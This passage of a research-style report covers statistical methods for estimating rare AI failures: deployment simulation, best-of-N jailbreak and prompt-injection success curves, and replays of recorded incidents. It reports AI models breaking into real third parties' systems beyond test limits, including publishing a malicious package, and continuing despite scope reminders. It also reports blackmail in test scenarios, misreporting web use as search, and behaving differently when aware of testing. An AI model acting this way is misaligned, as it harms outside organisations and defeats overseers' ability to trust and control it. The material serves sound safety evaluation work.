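The low-compute methods did no better on two much larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. All the methods did worse on two more serious behaviours, in longer responses assessed by an AI judge. One was direct encouragement of suicide. The small model never did this in as many as 10% of its responses, even when explicitly instructed to.

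These results seem hard to reconcile with the large savings from iterative unalignment, a method Xun and colleagues did not test. The difference is probably that Yang and colleagues could raise the probability of a known token directly, whereas the methods in PosteriorBench had only a record of whether each response showed the behaviour to work from. Most agent failures are closer to the second case. Testers can see whether an agent emailed the wrong customer, but its successful runs may not show how close it came to doing so.

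### Replaying real conversations

All these methods start from prompts that someone has chosen or generated. OpenAI instead takes its test situations from real use. Its *Deployment Simulation* estimates how often a new model will misbehave after release:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
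3. Let the new model write the next response.
4. Have an AI grader check each response for known kinds of misbehaviour, and search the responses for new kinds.
5. After release, measure the same rates in real conversations and compare them with the forecast.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this on several GPT-5 models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including those used to check the forecasts. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates.

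OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of 1.5 times, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high.

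Williams and colleagues compared Deployment Simulation with a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It is mainly useful for detecting change. Where a rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. The researchers could also compare it with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts for 13 large changes. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 correctly, and the usual tests predicted 7.

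Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the real service. When the researchers removed that source of error from their calculations, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. Changes in users' conversations from one model to the next therefore mattered less than they had expected, at least for models this similar.

Using real conversations in tests also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% for several conventional tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even three million clean results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

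Agents are harder to replay because the files and services they act on have since changed, and a test must not delete anything real. The researchers therefore used another model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to some services. They tried this on about 120,000 runs of coding agents used by OpenAI staff.

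OpenAI then asked a GPT-5.4 judge to pick out the real run from pairs of real and simulated ones. The judge wrongly chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked this extra information. The higher figure is almost exactly what guessing would produce, but it doesn't prove that rare misbehaviour occurs equally often in real and simulated runs. A better check was to simulate GPT-5.4 using its own past runs. OpenAI says the simulated rates of misbehaviour matched the real ones "just about" to within the margin of error.

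Deployment Simulation still depends on counting, so its sample size limits which failures it can detect. In OpenAI's experiments, it could not measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure just below that threshold would still happen nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has less than a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This would apply importance sampling to situations instead of outputs.

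Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. When the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The estimates were still accurate enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones.

### What each method would miss

| Method | Main assumption | Failures it would miss |
|---|---|---|
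| Counting clean runs | The tests match real use | Those rarer than about 3 in n |
| Forecasting from the ten highest scores | The worst queries in use continue the trend in the test | Those with a cause that no test query shares |
| Importance sampling | The altered model covers all the main routes to failure | Those that take a neglected route, or start from another prompt |
| Splitting and weighted ensembles | A score or grouping shows which runs are heading for failure | Those that come without warning, or start from another prompt |
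| Deployment Simulation | New conversations resemble recent ones, and simulated tools behave like real ones | Those below about 1 in 200,000 messages, or in new kinds of use |

As tested here, importance sampling and weighted ensembles measure the probability of rare outcomes in one known situation. They could show that an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting a folder in response to a particular request. An operator would still need to know how many requests carry that risk. Dorman and colleagues propose measuring very small probabilities for a few prompts, then using the approach of Jones and colleagues to extrapolate to many.

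Even the combination would miss failures in situations that the test prompts cannot produce. Suppose an agent always fails in one situation out of 10,000. If that situation already occurs in a company's records, replaying 300,000 past conversations would reveal the failure about 30 times. But if it depends on a payment tool that the company launches together with the new agent, none of the records contain it, and replaying more of them will not help. Williams and colleagues accept this limit and warn against relying on their results when a model gains major new abilities or tools. Jones and colleagues add that attackers may change their queries in response to the model.

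The alternative is to search for such situations deliberately, for example by having people or other models try to make the agent fail. This can uncover a failure that no random sample would contain. But a search may find failures that would never occur in practice, and it can miss others if it covers the wrong situations. Someone who finds a dangerous situation this way can run the agent in it repeatedly to measure how often it fails, but needs other evidence to estimate how often the situation will arise.

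## What repeated attempts gain an attacker

An attacker who can retry needs only one success, so the chance of success rises with the number of attempts. In a *best-of-N* attack, the attacker draws up to N outputs and stops at the first harmful one. (Operators also use best-of-N to improve answers, with a scorer choosing the output.) If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is the fleet formula.

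An attacker can get answers that a model rarely gives by repeating a request enough times. If a model gives a harmful answer to some request once in 1,000 times, few ordinary users will see it, but someone who asks 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting it. If the model refuses the request every time, repeating it gains nothing, and the attacker has to find a different situation.

### One request and many requests

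Safety tests usually report an average over many harmful requests, and this average behaves very differently from the success rate on any one of them. Take three requests whose chances of success per attempt are 0.5, 0.05 and 0.001:

| Attempts | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.001 | Average success | Average failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.1% | 18.4% | 81.6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40.1% | 1.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
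| 100 | 100% | 99.4% | 9.5% | 69.6% | 30.4% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63.2% | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 99.995% | 99.998% | 0.0015% |

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. With p = 0.05, it halves about every 14 attempts. The average failure rate across requests shrinks much more slowly, because the easy requests succeed early and nearly all the failures remaining after 100 attempts come from the hardest request. Going from 1 attempt to 10 divides the average by only 1.5, going from 10 to 100 divides it by 1.7, and going from 100 to 1,000 divides it by 2.5.

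A tester who knew only the average success rate for one attempt, 18.4%, and assumed it applied to each of the three requests would predict 87% success after ten attempts, but the true rate is 47%.

### Where the power law comes from

Before 2025, researchers had found that the average failure rate often follows a *power law*, meaning it is proportional to N^(−b), where N is the number of attempts and b is a constant. Each tenfold increase in attempts then divides the failure rate by the same factor. This was puzzling because simple probability predicts an exponential decline for each request.

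*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data from two earlier studies, one that ran small models on 128 mathematics problems and another that attacked commercial and open models with 159 harmful prompts. On each problem or prompt, the failure rate fell exponentially with repeated attempts, but the average across all of them followed a power law for most models.

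An attacker's average failure rate after N attempts depends on how many requests have a per-attempt success probability p close to zero. Requests with p well above 1/N have almost certainly succeeded by then, and those with p well below 1/N probably have not, so the average failure rate is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. If the share of requests with p below x is proportional to x^b when x is small, the average failure rate is proportional to N^(−b).

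Schaeffer and colleagues proved this in both directions. If the probability density of p near zero is C p^(b−1), then for large N

−ln(average success) ≈ C Γ(b) N^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The left side is almost the same as average failure once most requests have succeeded. Conversely, under mild conditions, an average that follows this law must come from such a density. With b = 0.3, tenfold more attempts leave about half of the unsuccessful requests still unsuccessful. With b = 1, they leave a tenth.

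One model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every prompt succeeded against it within the number of attempts allowed. The average failure of attacks on it fell faster because there was no group of very resistant prompts to slow the decline.

The per-request probabilities here are similar to the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues used. Their Gumbel-tail forecast depends on the highest probabilities in a set of queries, whereas an attacker's progress over many attempts depends on the lowest.

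### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Testing every request 1,000 times is expensive, so a developer may want to predict the result from fewer attempts. Estimating p for each request from 100 attempts and putting it into the formula underestimates the risk, because a request that never succeeds in those attempts gets an estimate of zero. A request with a true p of 0.003 has a 74% chance of no success in 100 attempts, but a 95% chance of at least one in 1,000.

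Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by estimating how p is spread over all the requests together. They assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1). The forecast has three steps:

1. The tester makes n attempts at each request, say 100, and counts the successes.
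2. Software finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. If p has a Beta distribution, the counts follow what statisticians call a Beta-Binomial distribution, which allows for luck in the 100 attempts.
3. The tester takes the share of requests that had no success in n attempts and shrinks it to the larger number of attempts, N:

success at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose that 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts. If α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%; if α is 0.2, it is 75%. A larger α therefore means faster growth from the same starting point. (Feng and colleagues at one point describe a small α as a sign of rapid growth, which contradicts their own formula.)

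The forecasting method was tested on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two target models and two automated graders. The true success rates after 1,000 attempts ranged from 72% to 100%. Forecasts from 100 attempts were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The largest error was a forecast of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%.

The number of requests also affects the error, because α describes a set of requests, not a model in general. With only 40 of the 159 requests, the average error was 2.9 points. A developer who tests one set of requests would need a new estimate if users sent different ones.

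### Is it really a power law?

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the exponent is not fixed. He attacked open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 400 harmful prompts, and extended the attack on two of them to 10,000 attempts per prompt. In his data, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. With an exponent of 0.1, 79% of the prompts that had not yet succeeded would still be unsuccessful after ten times as many attempts, compared with only 1% with an exponent of 2.

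In Biroli's model, the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve. Very small values of p are then rarer than under any power law, so average failure falls faster and faster as attempts accumulate. He fitted this model and the Beta distribution to the first 100 attempts and compared their forecasts for up to 10,000 attempts. For the two AI models he tested, his forecasts of the share of prompts with no success were typically off by a factor of 1.2, while the Beta forecasts were off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9.

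Biroli also offers a different explanation for an exponential decline that other researchers had reported at large N. He attributes it to the limited size of the dataset. The three-request example shows the same decline. Its average failure rate drops by a factor of about 8,000 between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, because only one request is left and no harder one exists to take its place. Any finite set of prompts must eventually reach this point. When Biroli drew smaller random sets from his prompts, the exponential decline began earlier, which supports his explanation. Llama 3 8B may have departed from the power law for the same reason, since the test used only 159 prompts.

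The dispute makes little difference to a forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000. On the smaller of Biroli's two models, the methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Beyond that, a fixed exponent probably makes a model look safer than it is. Feng and colleagues' forecasts were too low in 9 of 12 cases, as expected if the exponent rises. But Biroli tested only small open models, and most of his attempts relied on access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service do not have.

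### What counts as a success

These curves all depend on a grader that decides whether an answer was harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, asked Llama 2 7B, an old open model, to answer 50 harmful requests 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8. They left the wording of the requests unchanged. They then graded the answers in several ways and counted a request as a success if at least one of its 100 answers passed:

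| Grading method | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| No known refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| AI grader that checks for a specific, convincing answer | 50% |
| Informal review by one person | about 42% |

The 100% figure means only that every request had at least one answer without a listed refusal phrase. Some of those answers were incoherent text that contained words from the request. If 5% of a model's answers lack such a phrase, a request has a 99.4% chance of counting as a success within 100 attempts.

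The more answers a grader checks, the more likely it is to flag at least one harmless answer as harmful. If it wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, false successes accumulate by the same formula, with f in place of p. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 1% error rate, which would turn 39.5% of requests into apparent successes after 50 attempts even if the model never gave a harmful answer. After 1,000 attempts, the figure would be over 99.99%. To keep this figure below 5% at 1,000 attempts, the grader could wrongly flag at most about one harmless answer in 20,000.

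Missed harmful answers distort the result much less. A grader that misses half of them halves the measured p, so the attacker appears to need twice as many attempts. For a request with p = 0.05, measured success after 100 attempts falls from 99.4% to 92%.

Grader error could explain even the 50% figure, since a false-positive rate of 0.7% would be enough to produce it. The informal review makes this unlikely, because its verdicts on which requests had succeeded largely matched the AI grader's. In the main benchmark, where the same model answered each unchanged request only once, that grader found no successes. Repetition therefore probably did reveal harmful answers that a single test would have missed. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may make such answers improbable without ruling them out. With 50 requests, chance could also have moved the 50% figure by about 14 percentage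 points either way.

False positives can also change the shape of the curve. They make every request appear to succeed at least at the false positive rate, f, so the average failure rate eventually falls exponentially as attempts increase. This may have affected some of Biroli's results. In a blind human audit of answers from one of his models, only 14% of those flagged by his main grader were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter grader. The exponential decline for that model began at around 100 attempts with the main grader, but had not begun by 10,000 with the stricter one. The main grader's false positives may have made the decline start earlier, although a broader definition of harm could have done so too.

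### Repeated attacks on agents

Agents also face *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. A few developers publish success rates for different numbers of attempts, as Anthropic did in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat's report on the card, a single attempt against an agent that operates a computer through the screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

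If every attempt in the computer-use test had had the same independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would have been practically certain to succeed. The actual rate of 78.6% implies that some of the attacker's goals were much harder to achieve than others. An earlier benchmark by the security company Gray Swan gives three points on such a curve for Claude Opus 4.5, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*:

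| Attempts | Measured success | If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

Between 10 and 100 attempts, the attacker's failure rate fell from 66.4% to 37%. If it fell by the same factor again, success at 1,000 attempts would be about 79%, and if the exponent rises as Biroli found, success would be higher. But two points are a weak basis for a forecast, and none of the formulas above account for an attacker who changes the attack after each failure, and so may do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first.

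Newer models are more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that this resistance improved more than any other aspect of agent safety the company tested. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark. The earlier percentages are therefore a poor guide to current risk, but they show how much a one-attempt score can understate a persistent attacker's success.

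### What defenders can do

Developers can report how often attacks succeed after different numbers of attempts, instead of giving a single score. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing these results as a curve, along with the definition of success and a baseline in which testers repeat the unchanged request equally often. The baseline shows how much the attack method adds beyond repetition alone. In a comparison of safety documents from mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic showed how prompt-injection success grew with repeated attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score and Google and Meta did not show the growth either.

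A single score can also misrank attack methods. Feng and colleagues found that one method was less successful than another against GPT-4.1-mini on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A developer who ranked the two by first-attempt success would have prepared for the wrong one.

Operators can limit the number of attempts per account. If a request has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, an account limited to 20 attempts has about a 2% chance of getting one. The limit does little if an attacker can open 1,000 accounts, because at least one of the 20,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed. Operators therefore also need to look for similar requests across accounts. A long series of refusals to one user is a useful warning, even though each refusal on its own looks like the system working properly.

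Prompt injection attempts are harder to count by user, since the attacker may never open an account. One malicious web page gives the attacker a new attempt each time an agent reads it. The operator would have to count suspicious instructions by source instead.

A single refusal is also weak evidence that the model will refuse next time, since even a model that complies with a request half the time will often refuse it once. By the 3/n bound for clean tests, 100 refusals in a row show only that p is below about 3%. At a rate of 3%, another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) makes a similar point about a public test in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed. He still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage. By the same bound, those failures suggest a success rate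 below about 1 in 2,000 for attacks of the same kind, but a more skilled attacker might succeed more often.

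## Re-running recorded incidents to separate accident from tendency

When an agent does something harmful, its operator usually has a record of only one run. One run isn't enough to tell whether the harm was a fluke or what the agent nearly always does in that situation. Investigators can find out by cutting the record off at some point and having the model continue from there many times.

### How a replay works

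The method is a form of *resampling*, which means drawing again from the same model at the same point:

1. Take the record of the run, with everything the model wrote and every tool result it received.
2. Cut it off at a chosen point, such as just before the harmful action.
3. Let the same model continue from there, say 100 times, with fresh draws each time.
4. Count the continuations in which the action recurs.
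5. Change one piece of evidence in the record, then draw and count again.

Say a support agent wrongly denied a refund. If it denies it again in only 2 of 100 continuations, the original denial was mostly bad luck. If it does so in 95, the agent tends to deny refunds in this context, and step 5 may show why. For example, the count might fall from 95 to 3 when the investigator rephrases an odd sentence in the customer's request.

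The count estimates the chance of the action given everything before the cut. Harm may be almost certain from that point even if the agent rarely reaches it, so investigators also need to try earlier cuts. If 3% of continuations from just before step 10 end in a denial, compared with 95% from just after it, the outcome depended on step 10. For very long runs, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating AI misbehaviour, suggests finding such steps by binary search. It also notes that a replay requires the full message history and copies of the agent's files. Another model may have to stand in for live services, as in OpenAI's Deployment Simulation.

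Replaying a run shows which parts of the agent's reasoning affected the outcome more reliably than reading it does. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a test scenario in which models resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. They took 20 blackmail runs from each of four models and generated 100 continuations at each sentence of the reasoning. Sentences about the model's own survival had almost no effect on the outcome, while sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect, so someone who read a single run could easily have blamed the wrong sentences.

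### Four incidents in seven runs

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. It described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional organisation's network. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products.

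- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It did this in four separate runs.
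- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up, but the command for doing so did not work, and it went on to break into a third party's system.

Anthropic has replayed the first three incidents in depth.

### A lucky ending

In July, Anthropic treated the research model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign. The model was the newest of the three in that first report, and the only one that recognised a real target and stopped unprompted. Anthropic warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, but said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

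The replays undermined this reading. When Anthropic cut the record at the point where the model had stopped and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of continuations. Stopping was the rare draw, and carrying on with the attack was the norm. The company then edited the record and tried again:

| Change to the record | Continuations that stopped within ten actions |
|---|---|
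| None | 5.5% |
| Company's details look fictitious | 0% |
| Model's reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by asserting that the situation is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begins by asserting that the situation is real | 100% |

The neutral statement, which serves as a control, raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%. This suggests that inserting any text may affect the outcome. But that effect is far too small to explain the jump to 100%, so the assertion that the target was real mattered.

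The model's earlier mistake was less of an accident. Before the attack, it had run a series of checks on whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that this internet was a replica. When Anthropic replayed this deliberation, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. A separate copy, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, classified 66% of it as pointing to the real internet, compared with 31% for the model during the run.

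The model would not necessarily have behaved safely in the other 25% of replays. In another experiment, Anthropic gave it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The model never attacked the real targets, but it always began looking for other targets that might be simulated. Given enough time, it could have mistaken another real system for part of the exercise.

### Persistence within a run

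Anthropic also cut each record just before the model took a harmful course and sampled one more turn. Mythos 5 took the harmful course in about 77% of continuations, Opus 4.7 in about 83%, and the research model in nearly all of them. From those points on, the harm therefore reflected a tendency rather than an accident of sampling.

The edits affected models differently. Given technical signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 said it was real, or at least hedged, in 88% of continuations at one point in the run, up from about 11%. But it took actions outside the exercise about as often as before. Only a line explicitly stating that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and it still looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of continuations.

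Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was real, and more evidence of this made little difference. It kept interacting with the company's systems in 69% of unedited continuations and in 67% when the record included a business registration. Whether it had permission did matter. The rate fell to 23% when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when a message from the operator forbade it.

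Mythos 5 also responded to a message about permission, but not for long. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the point of the replay:

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic attributes the decline to momentum, meaning that the more the agent has already done towards a goal, the more likely it is to continue. Replays of the other two incidents showed the same pattern. However, an instruction may also have less effect simply because it is further back in the text, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations. Inserting unrelated material between the reminder and the decision would test the effect of distance. Under either explanation, an operator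 who states the limits once, at the start of a run of a thousand actions, should not count on the agent following them to the end.

Other evidence fits the momentum explanation better. Anthropic paused the recorded run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. Within about 200 more actions, that share fell to about 15%, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

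### Would the agent have stopped eventually?

The research model had a 5.5% chance of stopping within ten actions, but it could have gone on for hundreds. If each window of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance, the model's chance of stopping within 200 actions would be 1 − (1 − 0.055)^20, or 68%, by the fleet formula. Anthropic raises this possibility, but adds that the model might continue indefinitely if its decisions are largely correlated. The company does not know which is closer to the truth.

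The 5.5% figure is compatible with both. Suppose that in one continuation out of ten, something in the model's reasoning leaves it open to stopping, with a 55% chance in each window. In the other nine, it never stops. The average over the first window is again 5.5%, but the later windows look very different:

| Windows of ten actions | Independent 5.5% chance in each | Only one continuation in ten can stop |
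|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 25% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 43% | 10% |
| 20 | 68% | 10% |
| 50 | 94% | 10% |

The problem of telling rare draws from rare situations also arises within a single run. Longer replays could settle it. Investigators would take the continuations that had not stopped after ten actions and run them for two more windows of ten actions each. If about 5.5% stopped in the first window and about 5.5% of the remainder stopped in the second, the independent model would be a good approximation. If the rate dropped towards zero, the remaining runs would be ones in which the agent was very unlikely to stop.

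The momentum results make correlation more likely, since each further action seems to commit the agent more firmly. But the chance of stopping also depends on what the agent finds. It was zero when the company looked fictitious, and it might rise sharply if the agent found, say, a message from a worried employee. Even if the windows were independent, the average wait for a stop would be about 18 windows, or 180 actions, which is ample time to do damage.

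### Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts

Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model might have had internet access. Six of those runs contained a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate depends mostly on which runs the company chose to count, so it is not the failure probability of a Claude agent. The automated search missed some transcripts, so the fourth incident came to light only later. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further cases as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. This rate is about 3,000 times lower because the company added a vast number of runs in which this kind of failure could hardly occur.

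A more useful denominator would be the number of runs with the same conditions: an open connection that the instructions denied, no stated limits on targets, and a task the agent could not complete as intended. Nobody has published that number. Anthropic instead rebuilt such a situation with simulated systems. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person. Of two newer models, Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

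The gap between 82% and 1 in 23,500 suggests that the misbehaviour was rare more because the situation was rare than because it took an unlikely random sample. The rebuilt scenario probably exaggerates the risk, since the AI system that ran it was trying to provoke misbehaviour. But even if the true figure for Mythos 5 were ten times lower, at about 8%, it would still be around 1,900 times the rate in the first scan.

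The clustering of the real incidents is further evidence. Four of the six runs in the first scan came from the same test and hit the same company. Suppose, for illustration, that the 141,006 runs had consisted of 141 tests with about 1,000 runs each, and that every run had carried the same independent 1 in 23,500 risk of a break-in. The chance that any test would produce four or more break-ins would then be about 1 in 50,000. A shared cause is a much better explanation, and Anthropic identified an obvious one, the company's name.

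The model's behaviour in these situations still depended partly on chance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a margin of error from roughly 11% to 35%). As in Khurdi's tests, a single run would usually have shown nothing wrong.

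If the situation is the main cause, changing it is the most effective remedy. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic tells its testing partners to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents often look elsewhere when a target is offline. It also tells them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment, which may be false. The replays also support letting agents end a broken task. When the research model's instructions allowed this without penalty, it ended the task in every continuation within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When continuations began later, while it was deliberating about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them.

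### What replays leave uncertain

All the replays began in the middle of a run, with the agent's earlier actions in its context, so some of the misbehaviour may have come from the model continuing what it had started. The replays also cannot show how likely the agent was to reach that point.

This matters even more when investigators have a new model continue an old model's record. Opus 5 never went ahead at the chosen point in the Mythos 5 record, but nearly always did in the research model's record. In both cases it was continuing actions it had not chosen and might never have taken.

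The counts also depend on how AI graders classify each continuation. Two of Anthropic's experiments started at the same point in the Mythos 5 record but evidently counted different things. In one, the model went ahead with its plan in about 77% of single-turn continuations. In the other, it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of continuations, even though these lasted five turns. Anthropic trusts comparisons between edited and unedited records more than any single percentage, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient will often distort the results for both in a similar way.

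An edit to a model's reasoning may change nothing only because the inserted text didn't fit. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into models' reasoning to discourage blackmail. Handwritten sentences had little effect, and the models often ignored them or quickly reversed course. Sentences with the same meaning had much larger effects when the model itself had produced them by resampling from that point, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. Poor fit is a less likely explanation for why signs of the real internet didn't affect Mythos 5's actions, because the edits in that case did change what it wrote about its surroundings.

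The hardest question is whether results from simulations apply to the real world. In the rebuilt scenario, the models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they correctly stated that some or all of the situation was fake. They might take such actions less often in a setting they believed was real. But a model that recognises a test may also behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they knew they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). This problem may be growing. Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). The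 company said little about whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse.

A high replay rate also doesn't show whether the agent knew it was doing wrong, since an agent can make the same honest mistake in 95% of continuations. *Model Incrimination*, a study of six cases of suspicious behaviour, therefore uses the model's reasoning only to form hypotheses, which it then tests by changing the environment. The study accepts an explanation when several independent experiments agree. In one case, the model Kimi K2 Thinking took shortcuts because it tended to avoid effort, but the experiments could not rule out that it knew the user would object.

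Most of the evidence on the Claude incidents comes from Anthropic, which built the models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the incidents. According to The Decoder, METR argues that outside investigators need to be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. With transcripts alone, investigators would have seen the research model's reassuring ending but could not have found out how rarely it occurs.

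## Voting and selection among several draws from one model

An operator can draw several outputs before the agent acts, then either take the most common one or let a scorer choose. Voting removes many errors that come from rare draws. Selection can remove them too, but if the scorer ranks harmful outputs above safe ones, extra draws make harm more likely.

### How voting works

*Self-consistency* has the model answer the same question many times and takes the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). With 40 answers per question, it raised the score of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, on a set of school-level maths problems from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Their explanation is that many lines of reasoning lead to the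 right answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different wrong answers.

Suppose that three draws are independent and each is wrong with probability p. The majority is wrong if two or three of them are wrong, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

At p = 1% this is about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,400. The table extends the calculation to more draws, assuming only two possible answers.

| Chance that one draw is wrong | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 11 wrong | Majority of 101 wrong |
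|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.03% | Practically zero |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |

In the last row, the model's most likely answer is wrong, so more votes make that answer more likely to win. Voting has much the same effect as lowering the temperature, because both make the most likely answer even more likely to be chosen.

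Majority voting can make a harmful action rarer or more common, depending on how often the model proposes it. In Khurdi's review-board task, Claude Opus 4.6 made a forbidden change in about 16% of runs and Llama 3.3 70B in 75%. If an operator took the majority of three independent proposals, and each was as likely to include the change as a full run was to make it, the rate would fall to about 7% for Opus but rise to 84% for Llama. If the change went ahead only when all three proposals included it, the rates would be 0.4% for Opus and 42% for Llama.

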